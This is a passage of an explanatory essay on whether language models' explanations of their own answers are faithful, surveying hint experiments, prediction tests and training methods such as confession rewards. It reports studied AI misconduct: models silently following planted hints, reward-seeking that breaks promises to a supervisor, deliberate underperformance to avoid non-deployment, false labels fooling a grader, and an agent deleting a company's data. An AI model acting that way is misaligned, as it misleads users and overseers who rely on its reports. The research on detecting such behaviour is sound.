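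The researchers also measured which parts of the added training mattered for choosing and which for reporting. On a scale where 1 means the two patterns are identical, similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that didn't. One would expect the same parts to matter for both if the reports depended on the process they described. But all the accurate models started from the later version of Qwen3 and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier version, so some of the difference could come from the later version's longer training.

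### From a planted change to "why did you do that?"

Models can therefore have some access to their own workings, but the experiments made that access easy to use. The researchers planted a strong, artificial signal, told the model that it might be there and asked a question with a short answer. Nothing comparable happens when a doctor asks why a model diagnosed heart disease. The patient's age affected the diagnosis through ordinary processing, so a mechanism that responds to anomalies would not detect it.

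The experiments on weights are closer to what the doctor wants to know. But the models in those experiments had made thousands of similar choices in training, followed a simple rule, and only had to put a number on each of five attributes the researchers had listed. A medical record contains hundreds of details, and nobody gives the model a list of the ones that might have mattered. The deciding factor could be a combination of details, or something no doctor would think to mention, such as the order of the test results.

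If the man's age decided the diagnosis, the model would have answered differently had he been 42. The stored activations come only from the run in which he was 67, so even a model that could read them perfectly would also need to know how it responds to other patients. Models may have some of this knowledge, since Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped predict a model's answers better than outsiders' explanations did.

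The agent that deleted PocketOS's data may have had access to stored results from much of its session when it wrote that it had guessed, and it could have used them, as Claude did when it judged whether it had meant to say "bread". But in both published examples from that experiment, Claude also invented a reason for the word it accepted, and it backed away only from the bizarre reason. The agent's claim that it guessed is plausible, so its confidence doesn't show whether it used stored results or made the claim up.

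## Testing whether an explanation reports what drove the answer

Researchers have two main ways to test whether an explanation reports what drove an answer. They can introduce a known cause and check whether the explanation mentions it, or they can use the explanation to predict the model's answers to similar questions and count how often the predictions are correct.

### Planting a hint

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the first test step by step. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and notes the answer, say A. The researcher then repeats the question with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer, because the rest of the question stayed the same. The researcher then checks whether the model's explanation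 mentions the professor. Most of these experiments examine the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the test also works for explanations written afterward.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the best-known results. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the right answer to every example question was in the same position, such as option B. The models often picked the answer in that position for the new question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The pattern never appeared in their written reasoning, which gave reasons for whatever answer they had picked.

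In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Another team measured 59% for DeepSeek-R1, so the rate doesn't depend only on the model. It probably also depends on the hints and on what counts as acknowledging them.

In one case researchers also traced the model's computation. They gave it a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. The tracing showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

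### Eleven models that rarely volunteered the hint

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In the main experiment, the hint was either a tag marking an option as verified or a statement that a usually correct user believed that option was right.

When the prompt only told models to think step by step, they mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. The rate was 2% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling the models that their reasoning was being monitored barely changed the overall rate, which was 21.8%. But when Mehta asked them afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time.

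The 20.7% covers every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint, so it doesn't show that models see the hints and choose not to report them, as Mehta concludes. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked what GDP stands for, with a tag marking "General Development Plan" as verified. It answered "Gross Domestic Product", gave a correct explanation and didn't mention the tag. Mehta counts this as a failure to acknowledge the hint, but the explanation could be faithful without mentioning the tag, because the tag didn't drive the answer.

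Mehta counted 382 worrying cases, in which a model followed the hint without reporting it. All of them must come from the 3,819 trials in which the prompt did not ask models to look for hints, because models that were asked to always reported one. The rate in those trials is therefore 10%, though in some of these cases the model might have picked the same wrong answer without the hint.

The admissions are also weak evidence. A question about hints is leading, as Mehta acknowledges, and this one asked both whether the model had noticed a hint and whether the hint had influenced it. Mehta classes 317 of the 382 silent followers as having denied the hint when asked, which doesn't fit an admission rate of 99%. Both figures could be right if these models admitted noticing the hint but denied that it had influenced them. In that case, asking directly would have produced a false account of the cause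 most of the time.

Models ordered to report hints often reported hints that did not exist. When told to check for hints and state whether they would follow them, models reported a hint in every trial of the main experiment and in 85% to 90% of trials in a later one. But they also reported a hint in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. A report was therefore only about 1.2 to 1.5 times as likely when there was a hint as when there wasn't. The instruction also seems to have made models follow hints more often. In a separate comparison, the share of answers that followed the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%.

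The false reports may be less common than this figure suggests. Mehta detected mentions of hints by searching for words such as "hint" and phrases such as "note that", and nobody checked the results by hand. A model that wrote "I see no hints here" could therefore have been counted as reporting one.

### What silence about a hint means

Zaman and Srivastava object to the test itself because a few paragraphs can't list everything that influenced an answer, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. In their experiments on three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of explanations as unfaithful. They then replaced the written reasoning in these explanations with three dots. In many of their settings, the model changed its answer in more than 20% of cases, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it omitted the hint.

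Zaman and Srivastava also asked for many explanations of the same answer. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. With tags or visual marks as hints, asking for more explanations barely raised the chance of a mention. They take the first result as a sign that the explanations omitting the professor were incomplete, since the model could evidently mention the professor.

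This is less reassuring for a reader who gets only one explanation. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 did so would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. But a reader who asked once would have an 87% chance of getting an explanation that left the professor out. An explanation can also mislead by omission even if everything in it is true, as the one about chest pain did, and as the bank's did by leaving out the loan applicant's surname.

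To judge how well mentioning or omitting a hint indicates whether it drove the answer, a researcher also needs cases in which the hint made no difference. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) included such cases. They ran each question ten times with a hint and ten times without, then picked 150 cases in which the hint had strongly shifted the model's answer and 150 in which the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. Afterwards they asked the model why it had answered as it did.

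| Model and questions | Named the hint when it had shifted the answer | Named the hint when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B, moral judgments | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, moral judgments | 0% | 0% |

When the larger model mentions the hint in explaining its answer to an exam question, the likelihood ratio is about 13, which is good evidence that the hint affected the answer. When it doesn't mention the hint, the ratio is 62 ÷ 97, or 0.64, which would lower the probability that the hint mattered only from 50% to 39%. The moral judgments were about Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly, and the hint was the user's own opinion. The explanations of these judgments contained practically no information about the hint's effect, so a user who states an opinion and then gets agreement can't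 learn from them whether the opinion was the reason.

### When a model needs its written steps

We have more reason to trust a reasoning trace when the model could not have reached the answer without it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many steps of computation before it must output a token. If a problem takes more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and a reader of the trace then sees the same results that the model used. On an easy problem, the model may settle on its answer before it writes anything, and the trace can then have no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well, and another in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

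Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether models depend more on their written steps on harder tasks. They took problems a model had solved correctly, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the damaged step had not determined the result.

With the small model Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge exams and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy on these was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so errors led to wrong answers more often where the model was weaker. Differences in the type of error between tasks don't explain this pattern. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the school problems and 64.5% of harder arithmetic problems.

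This fits the argument, but a model that does poorly in a subject may also follow a wrong step because it can't detect the mistake, even if it didn't need to write the step down. If errors rarely spread, that is ambiguous too, because the model may have read the wrong steps and corrected them. Errors spread less in a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason at length, which often corrected them. The experiment also covered only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

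A model may need to write extra text to solve a problem, even if it doesn't need the content of that text. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which models solved problems they had previously failed once researchers added meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. The extra tokens gave the models more room to compute, but a reader would have learned nothing from them.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a model may need its trace and still use information from the prompt that the trace omits. Suppose the bank's model calculates in its trace that the repayments would take 38% of the applicant's income. The figure may be correct, and the model may need to write it down, but the applicant's surname could still change the decision without appearing in the trace. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) also makes the general point that a model may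 rely on both its written steps and reasoning it never writes.

The argument is therefore strongest for long calculations, where a reader can often check the steps anyway. It is weakest for judgments about people, which a model can make instantly and where a hidden cause does the most harm. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found that on tasks such as commonsense reasoning, how much the written steps influenced an answer did not always match how faithful they were. The argument gives no reason to trust post-hoc explanations.

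### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Planted hints are artificial, and an explanation that mentions one may still be wrong about everything else. Mayne and colleagues used the prediction test, which works with ordinary questions.

In their version, a model answers a question and explains its answer. The researchers then choose a counterfactual, a slightly different question. A second model, the predictor, gets the original question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then ask the first model the counterfactual and score both predictions.

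Over many questions, this gives the predictor's accuracy with and without explanations. The researchers' measure, called normalized simulatability gain, is:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor gets 80 of 100 counterfactuals right without explanations and 86 with them. On balance, the explanations removed six of the original 20 mistakes, so the gain is (0.86 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80), or 30%. Dividing by the original mistakes makes results comparable between predictors with different starting scores, since one that starts at 95% can't improve by six points. If the explanations had lowered the score from 80 to 75, the gain would be −25%.

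Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, drawn equally from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most pairs, the counterfactual was a real record that differed from the original in at most two details, which avoided patients with impossible combinations of symptoms. Five models served as predictors, and explanations helped them predict every model tested. The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in plain accuracy.

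Better explanations could not eliminate all of the remaining mistakes, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be predicted perfectly. For one version of Qwen3, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% with the explanations.

The averages also combine very different results for different subjects. The gain was 42.8% for predictions of diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, so a hospital would have more reason to read the model's explanations than an ethics committee using the same model.

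### What an outsider could have explained

A plausible explanation could help the predictor even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but came from another company or model family.

| Family | Gain from self-explanations | Gain from outsiders' explanations |
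|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, even when the outside model was stronger, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and outside models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of what made the self-explanations useful was therefore available to any capable model given the question and the answer. Nisbett and Wilson's strangers, who could give the same reasons as the shoppers, would have done well on this test whenever those reasons were correct.

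### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. About 15% of the smallest model's explanations were highly misleading, compared with 6% to 9% of those from leading models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

GPT-5.2's explanation of its answer to the car dilemma would have misled anyone using it to predict what the model would do. Someone who believed its principle of not taking active measures would have expected it to let the car continue into the four women too, but it swerved. Without the explanation, they might have wondered whether the victims' sex mattered, but the stated principle implies that it didn't. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation of the same dilemma.

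In the results for income, explanations were about as likely to mislead when Mayne and colleagues changed a sensitive characteristic (sex, race or age) as when they left that characteristic unchanged. Changing education or occupation made misleading explanations more common. The researchers suggest that most failures come more from the difficulty of describing how the main factors combine than from any attempt to hide bias.

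### Odd behavior is harder to explain

The gains come from questions with two possible answers and a short list of facts. Karvonen and colleagues studied cases closer to those that make users ask "why?". Their system searched models' replies to real user prompts for unexpected behavior. An AI investigator then edited the prompt in different ways, collected new replies and measured how often the behavior returned.

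In one case, Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. The code took two inputs named "max" and "min", and the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only one of 30 replies, so the original names had caused the misreading.

In another, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its reasoning trace, it cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies. Nobody had planted this position effect, which resembles the one in the stockings experiment.

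Karvonen and colleagues then ran the prediction test on such cases. Five predictors, from small models to Claude Opus 4.8, did no better when given the self-explanations of two Qwen models that had not been specially trained to explain themselves. This conflicts with the positive results, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the tasks do. The predictors in their study also saw the model's whole reply, which may have left less for an explanation to add.

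The choice of cases probably matters too. A model that diagnoses heart disease in a 67-year-old with chest pain is doing roughly what a doctor would do, so a textbook reason will often predict its next answer. Karvonen and colleagues looked for replies that surprised an observer, where textbook reasons are likely to fail. An agent that deletes a live database is also a surprising case, so the gains of 11% to 37% are a poor guide to how useful its explanation is.

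### Whether predicting is the same as being faithful

An explanation can be false and still predict a model's decisions well. Suppose the bank's model refuses applicants from certain postcodes but gives low income as the reason. If people in those postcodes mostly have low incomes, the explanation will predict most of the model's decisions. It will fail only for well-paid people in those postcodes and badly paid people elsewhere, so a test that includes few of them will give it a high score.

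In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people and AI judges predict older models' answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations helped both groups. But post-hoc explanations helped the AI judges about as much as step-by-step reasoning did, even though only the reasoning could have influenced the model's answer. Better predictions therefore don't show whether a text helped produce the answer.

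A faithful explanation can also produce zero gain if it contains nothing new to the predictor, as when a model's explanation for choosing the cheaper of two identical flights is the price.

Carefully chosen counterfactuals can remove part of this gap. If the tester changes the postcode while holding income fixed, and then does the reverse, an explanation that wrongly attributes the answer to income will fail. An explanation that passes such tests has identified which facts in the input the answer depends on, which is what the loan applicant and the doctor need to know.

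An explanation can let people predict a model's answers without describing how the model reached them. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it had used another method. Its explanation would still let anyone predict its answers to other sums, as long as it adds correctly. Someone checking a sum can ignore the difference, but a researcher who wants to know when the model's arithmetic will fail needs the real method.

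### The dispute over written reasoning

The main claims of the two main papers are compatible, though their titles suggest otherwise, and the papers share an author, Noah Siegel. In "Chain of Thought Is Not Explainability", Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning isn't enough to explain a model's answer unless someone verifies it. In "A Positive Case for Faithfulness", Mayne and colleagues argue that explanations carry useful information on average, but they warn that an average may not be good enough where safety depends on the worst case. For example, explanations can improve predictions overall across a thousand cases and still be badly wrong in a particular patient's case.

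They differ more in the standard they set. Barez and colleagues say a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. Gains of a third fall far short of this. They also want the reasoning to be sound, though they concede that this part isn't strict. The requirement is odd, because a model that reasons badly and reports it accurately has given a faithful explanation.

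They are concerned with how people use written reasoning. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 research papers that used such reasoning, and 21.7% relied on it as an account of the model's computation. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so. The original version of July 2025 put the overall share at about 25%. A positive average gain does not justify this reliance, because these papers' methods assume that the account is right in each case.

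Mayne and colleagues criticize the hint test because better models fall for hints less often, which leaves researchers with fewer cases to study. Mehta's experiments in December 2025 still produced enough cases. Models chose the hinted wrong answer in 22% of trials across the main experiment, though the instruction to look for hints may have raised this rate.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that existing measures of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. Their objections are to tests that change the input and check how the output changes. A language model may give different answers to the same input, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, may also change the answer. And when a tester deletes the words an explanation cites, the model may answer from general knowledge instead, or the garbled text may cause unusual behavior.

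These problems call for careful testing, and each has at least a partial remedy. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 replies to each version of a prompt to separate real effects from chance. A tester can include trivial edits to see how much they change the answer. Using real records, as Mayne and colleagues did, avoids mangled text. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave the prediction test out of their discussion because they regard it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

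Sensitivity to trivial edits is also a valid test result. If removing a comma changes a diagnosis, the diagnosis depended partly on the comma, which no doctor would accept as a reason, and an explanation that cites only chest pain is incomplete.

### A small version of the prediction test

Anyone who can put new questions to a model can run the second test on a small scale. Suppose a café owner uses a chatbot to sort job applications. It rejects one applicant and explains that she has no experience of serving customers. The owner could proceed as follows:

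1. Submit the original application five times, each in a new chat with the memory feature off. If the chatbot rejects it only three times out of five, no explanation could predict its answers well, and the owner should pick a steadier case.
2. Write 20 altered applications before looking at any new answers. Some should change what the explanation mentions, for example by adding two years in a shop. Others should change things it doesn't mention, such as the applicant's name or the order of her previous jobs.
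3. Give a friend the original application and the chatbot's decision, and ask for a prediction about each altered version. Then show the friend the explanation and ask for new predictions.
4. Submit each altered application five times in new chats and record the majority decision.
5. Count the correct predictions and calculate the gain.

The friend's second set of predictions may be better just because the friend has had more time to think. The owner can avoid this by using another company's chatbot instead of the friend, with the explanation in one new chat and without it in another.

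Suppose the friend gets 12 of 20 predictions right without the explanation and 15 with it. Errors fall from 8 to 5, a gain of 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. That looks as good as the best result in the large study, but 20 cases are too few to rely on. If the explanation corrected four wrong predictions and made one right prediction wrong, a useless explanation would do at least that well by luck about 19% of the time.

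A test of this size is better at exposing a particular false explanation. If the chatbot still rejects the applicant all five times after the owner adds two years of shop work to her application, lack of experience can't be the whole reason. If it accepts her all five times under a different name, then whatever the overall gain, the explanation has left out a cause that the owner needs to know about.

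The result applies only to the kind of decision the owner tested. A chatbot that accurately explains its hiring decisions may still give an unreliable explanation of why it deleted the café's accounts.

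## How training shapes what a model says about itself

How a model explains itself depends partly on which responses graders rewarded during reinforcement learning, the kind of training that makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests, or a reward model, which is trained to predict people's ratings. A grader that sees only the text may score a false explanation above a true one.

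### Two explanations and their scores

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's surname. One explanation gives low income as the reason, and another says that the surname tipped the decision. A grader who reads only the text gives the income explanation 8 out of 10, because it sounds relevant and fair, and the surname explanation 3, because the reason is improper.

Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of the better-scoring explanation by 1.1 for every point of difference. One round then multiplies the odds of A by 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. A model that starts by writing the true explanation 80% of the time will write the false one 97% of the time after ten rounds. The scores depend only on the explanation, so this training does not discourage the model from using surnames.

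A grader who sometimes checks can reverse this. For example, the grader could rerun some applications with a different surname, then give 10 points to the explanation the rerun supports and 0 to the other.

| Share of cases checked | Average score for A (false) | Average score for B (true) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 5 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| 1 in 3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

Checking one case in five only slows the drift toward the false explanation. The grader has to check more than a third of cases before training favors the true one.

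Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, set up a similar conflict with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it algebra problems with a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use them. The reward model scored correct answers higher when the explanation didn't mention using the book. When the researchers had Llama write 16 responses and kept the highest-scoring one, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

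The rise in accuracy doesn't mean that the model copied more, because accuracy also rose by about 22 points when the researchers replaced the solution with an irrelevant one. The evidence is clearer from a second task, in which the model had to choose a pronoun for a sentence without relying on stereotypes about professions. Picking the best of 16 responses increased the effect of the profession on stereotypical answers from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, but admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. When Ferreira and colleagues instead trained the model on the reward model's preferences, they found a similar mismatch in seven of eight comparisons.

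To fix this, they reran each prompt without the forbidden clue and told the reward model whether the answer had changed. This reduced misleading explanations in both tasks, but the method requires knowing in advance which clue to remove.

Models' general descriptions of themselves are also unreliable. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' reports of how they would behave in a described situation correlated only weakly (0.04) with their actual behavior, and the reports understated harmful behavior. Asking about AI assistants in general produced better predictions (a correlation of 0.16) and removed most of the understatement. Training that rewards flattering self-descriptions could cause these errors, but so could imitation of texts about how helpful assistants behave.

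### Siding with the grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. This is hard to detect, because such a model behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed this. If each copy used the style its grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader rather than OpenAI's leadership.

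The researchers applied this method at four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

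In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

These experiments measured actions, so they don't show that explanations become less faithful as training continues. They also used unfinished versions of one model. But a grader may score explanations too. If a model keeps promises only when it believes the grader rewards honesty, its explanations might be candid only under the same condition.

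The experiments also show that a reasoning trace can omit the grader's influence. In evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of the model discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of traces but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases. So in at least 7% of cases, the model acted to please the grader without mentioning the grader in the trace.

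### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make admitting a fault free. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking as follows:

1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, style, safety and so on.
2. A system message asks the model for a report on its answer, called a confession.
3. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, including unstated ones, and assesses whether it followed each. It also lists any uncertainties and judgment calls.
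4. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the score for the answer.

A model that cheats in its answer therefore keeps any reward the cheating earned and can earn more by admitting it. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences with those word counts, although they were wrong, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

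The second grader can also make mistakes, so the model might learn to fool it too. Barak, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) that honesty will usually be easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution, so cheating earns more on average. A false confession might also succeed 50% of the time, but the model can support a true one by pointing to the line of code where it cheated. If that convinces the second grader more than 50% of the time, an honest confession earns more.

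OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to trick the grader with false labels, so it became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The same weak grader scored the confessions, yet the model eventually confessed to nearly 100% of its failures. This result supports the argument when faults are easy to point out.

OpenAI reports an average "false negative" probability of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, meaning that the model misbehaved and didn't confess in 4.4% of all trials. The share of misbehavior that it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. If it misbehaved in half of the trials, it failed to confess in 4.4 out of every 50 cases, or about 9%, but if it misbehaved in only a tenth of them, that share rises to 44%.

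### Confessing to the act but not the reason

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. When it hadn't misbehaved, its confessions changed little.

Results on one test seemed to get worse. The test gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose, because the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it did this to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline because the model confessed to the act, but someone asking why it answered wrongly would also need to know the motive.

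Confessions report whether a model followed its instructions. They are not designed to explain the model's behavior, and a model can break a rule without being able to identify the cause. In tests of whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer, an AI monitor often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning trace.

A model also cannot confess to something it has no information about. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. An agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's data could learn to report that nobody had authorized the deletion, but it could not learn to report why it deleted the data if it has no information about the reason.

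A model may also do better by confessing only to something minor. In the discussion of Barak and colleagues' post, a critic imagined a model that had subtly tampered with a measurement. Suppose the grader has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest account of it and marking it wrong. If the penalty is the same either way, admitting the tampering is 50 times as risky as omitting it. The team replied that it was exploring more powerful graders and heavy penalties for omissions. These would help only if the grader can sometimes discover what the model omitted.

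Other researchers have tried to train models to report honestly. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. The models then also admitted to hidden objectives when questioned, even when instructed not to. This transfer is impressive, but the objectives were written in the system prompt, so the models could report them by reading their input. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds parameters to a model and trains them to produce honest reports. The software switches these parameters off while the model writes its main answer, so training them can't change how the model behaves.

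Asking a model for a separate report may achieve little without training. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), researchers prompted a model to produce a structured self-report along with its answer. The report mirrored the answer, so it offered little independent evidence about what had happened.

### Training on explanations that pass a test

In confession training, a grader judges the model's honesty. In another approach, researchers experiment on the model to find out which explanations are accurate, then train it to produce those.

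In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained a model to explain its answers in text classification, such as deciding whether a post is positive or negative. They hid each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's confidence in its answer, then trained the model to name that word. To test an explanation, they removed the named word and checked whether the model's answer changed.

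For the larger of two models, the share of explanations that passed this test on positive and negative posts rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. A low share is unsurprising because removing one word rarely changes the answer, and only about 30% of the training examples passed. The gain was smaller on tasks the model had not trained on: 7.2 percentage points for judging whether one sentence follows from another and 4.4 for sorting news by topic. When the model had to rewrite the text instead of listing words, training on one task didn't reliably help with others.

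Doi and colleagues considered whether the model had only learned tricks for passing the test. They observed that it chose emotional words such as "hate" for posts but names such as "Iraq" for news, which suggests that it hadn't memorized a fixed list. But an outsider who had never seen the model's activations would choose similar words, so the difference doesn't show that the model used information about itself.

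In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) added a word or phrase to a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In their example, a man stays late to finish a colleague's report. Adding "secretly" might change the model's answer about his motive from being helpful to taking credit for the work. They then used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that mentioned the addition when it had changed the answer and left it out when it hadn't. A model that always mentioned the addition would therefore miss the reward whenever the addition hadn't changed the answer.

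Before training, whether an addition mattered was almost uncorrelated with whether the explanation mentioned it. Afterwards the correlation reached 0.664, and up to 0.691 on datasets that the models hadn't trained on. The improvement transferred much less to another kind of influence. After training on random words, Llama 3.1 8B improved somewhat at reporting the influence of a user's opinion, but Qwen3-8B did not. Neither model improved at reporting the influence of random words after training on user opinions.

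Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had affected their answer. The models learned to do this well but still struggled to mention the influential additions in their explanations. A model can have information about a cause and still leave that cause out of its explanation. Rewarding the explanation itself made a difference.

### How much a model gains from explaining itself

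Researchers can test whether such training draws on privileged access by training a different model on the same explanations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B exam questions with a hint and asked whether removing the hint would change its answer, and what the new answer would be. Qwen got both parts right 8.9% of the time without training and 83.4% with it. Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain Qwen's answers, got both parts right 58.1% of the time.

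The 25-point gap suggests that Qwen used information that Llama lacked, but the explainer's similarity to the model it explained could also account for the gap. In another task from Li and colleagues, models described what patterns in Llama 3.1 8B's activations represented. The closely related Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, with scores of 77.0 and 76.2 out of 100. The researchers also kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to explain it, so the explainer was no longer quite the same model. They recommend checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

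Results with hints may not carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions. They therefore trained models on the results of editing real users' prompts. They gave each model its own reply and a proposed edit, and trained it to predict whether the edit would change its behavior. The models improved on prompts from a different source and on planted hints, although their training included no hints.

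Training models to write explanations based on the same investigations gave weaker and mixed results. The researchers acknowledge that many of the explanations used for training were probably partly wrong or missed important causes, which may be one reason. The weaker results matter to users because naming a cause is harder than answering yes or no about a proposed edit, and a user who asks "why?" usually doesn't know which edit to propose.

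*Self-CTRL* (2026) instead uses the prediction test as a training score, which rewards a model for describing its behavior accurately, even if the behavior is embarrassing. For example, a model might explain that it refuses any prompt containing the word "bomb". The rule is crude, but if the description is accurate, readers can use it to predict needless refusals. Like the test itself, the score can also reward a false explanation that happens to predict most decisions.

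### A manner of confessing

Training on confessions might teach a model to recognize its faults, or it might only teach it to sound repentant. Testing it on faults alone can't distinguish these, because either change would produce more admissions. A test also needs cases in which the model did nothing wrong. Suppose a model confesses to 50% of its faults before training and 85% afterwards:

| | Confesses after a fault | Confesses without a fault | Likelihood ratio | d′ |
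|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 10 | 1.6 |
| After learning only to confess more readily | 85% | 27% | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| After learning to recognize faults better | 85% | 5% | 17 | 2.7 |

In the second row, the model admits far more of its faults, but each admission is weaker evidence than before.

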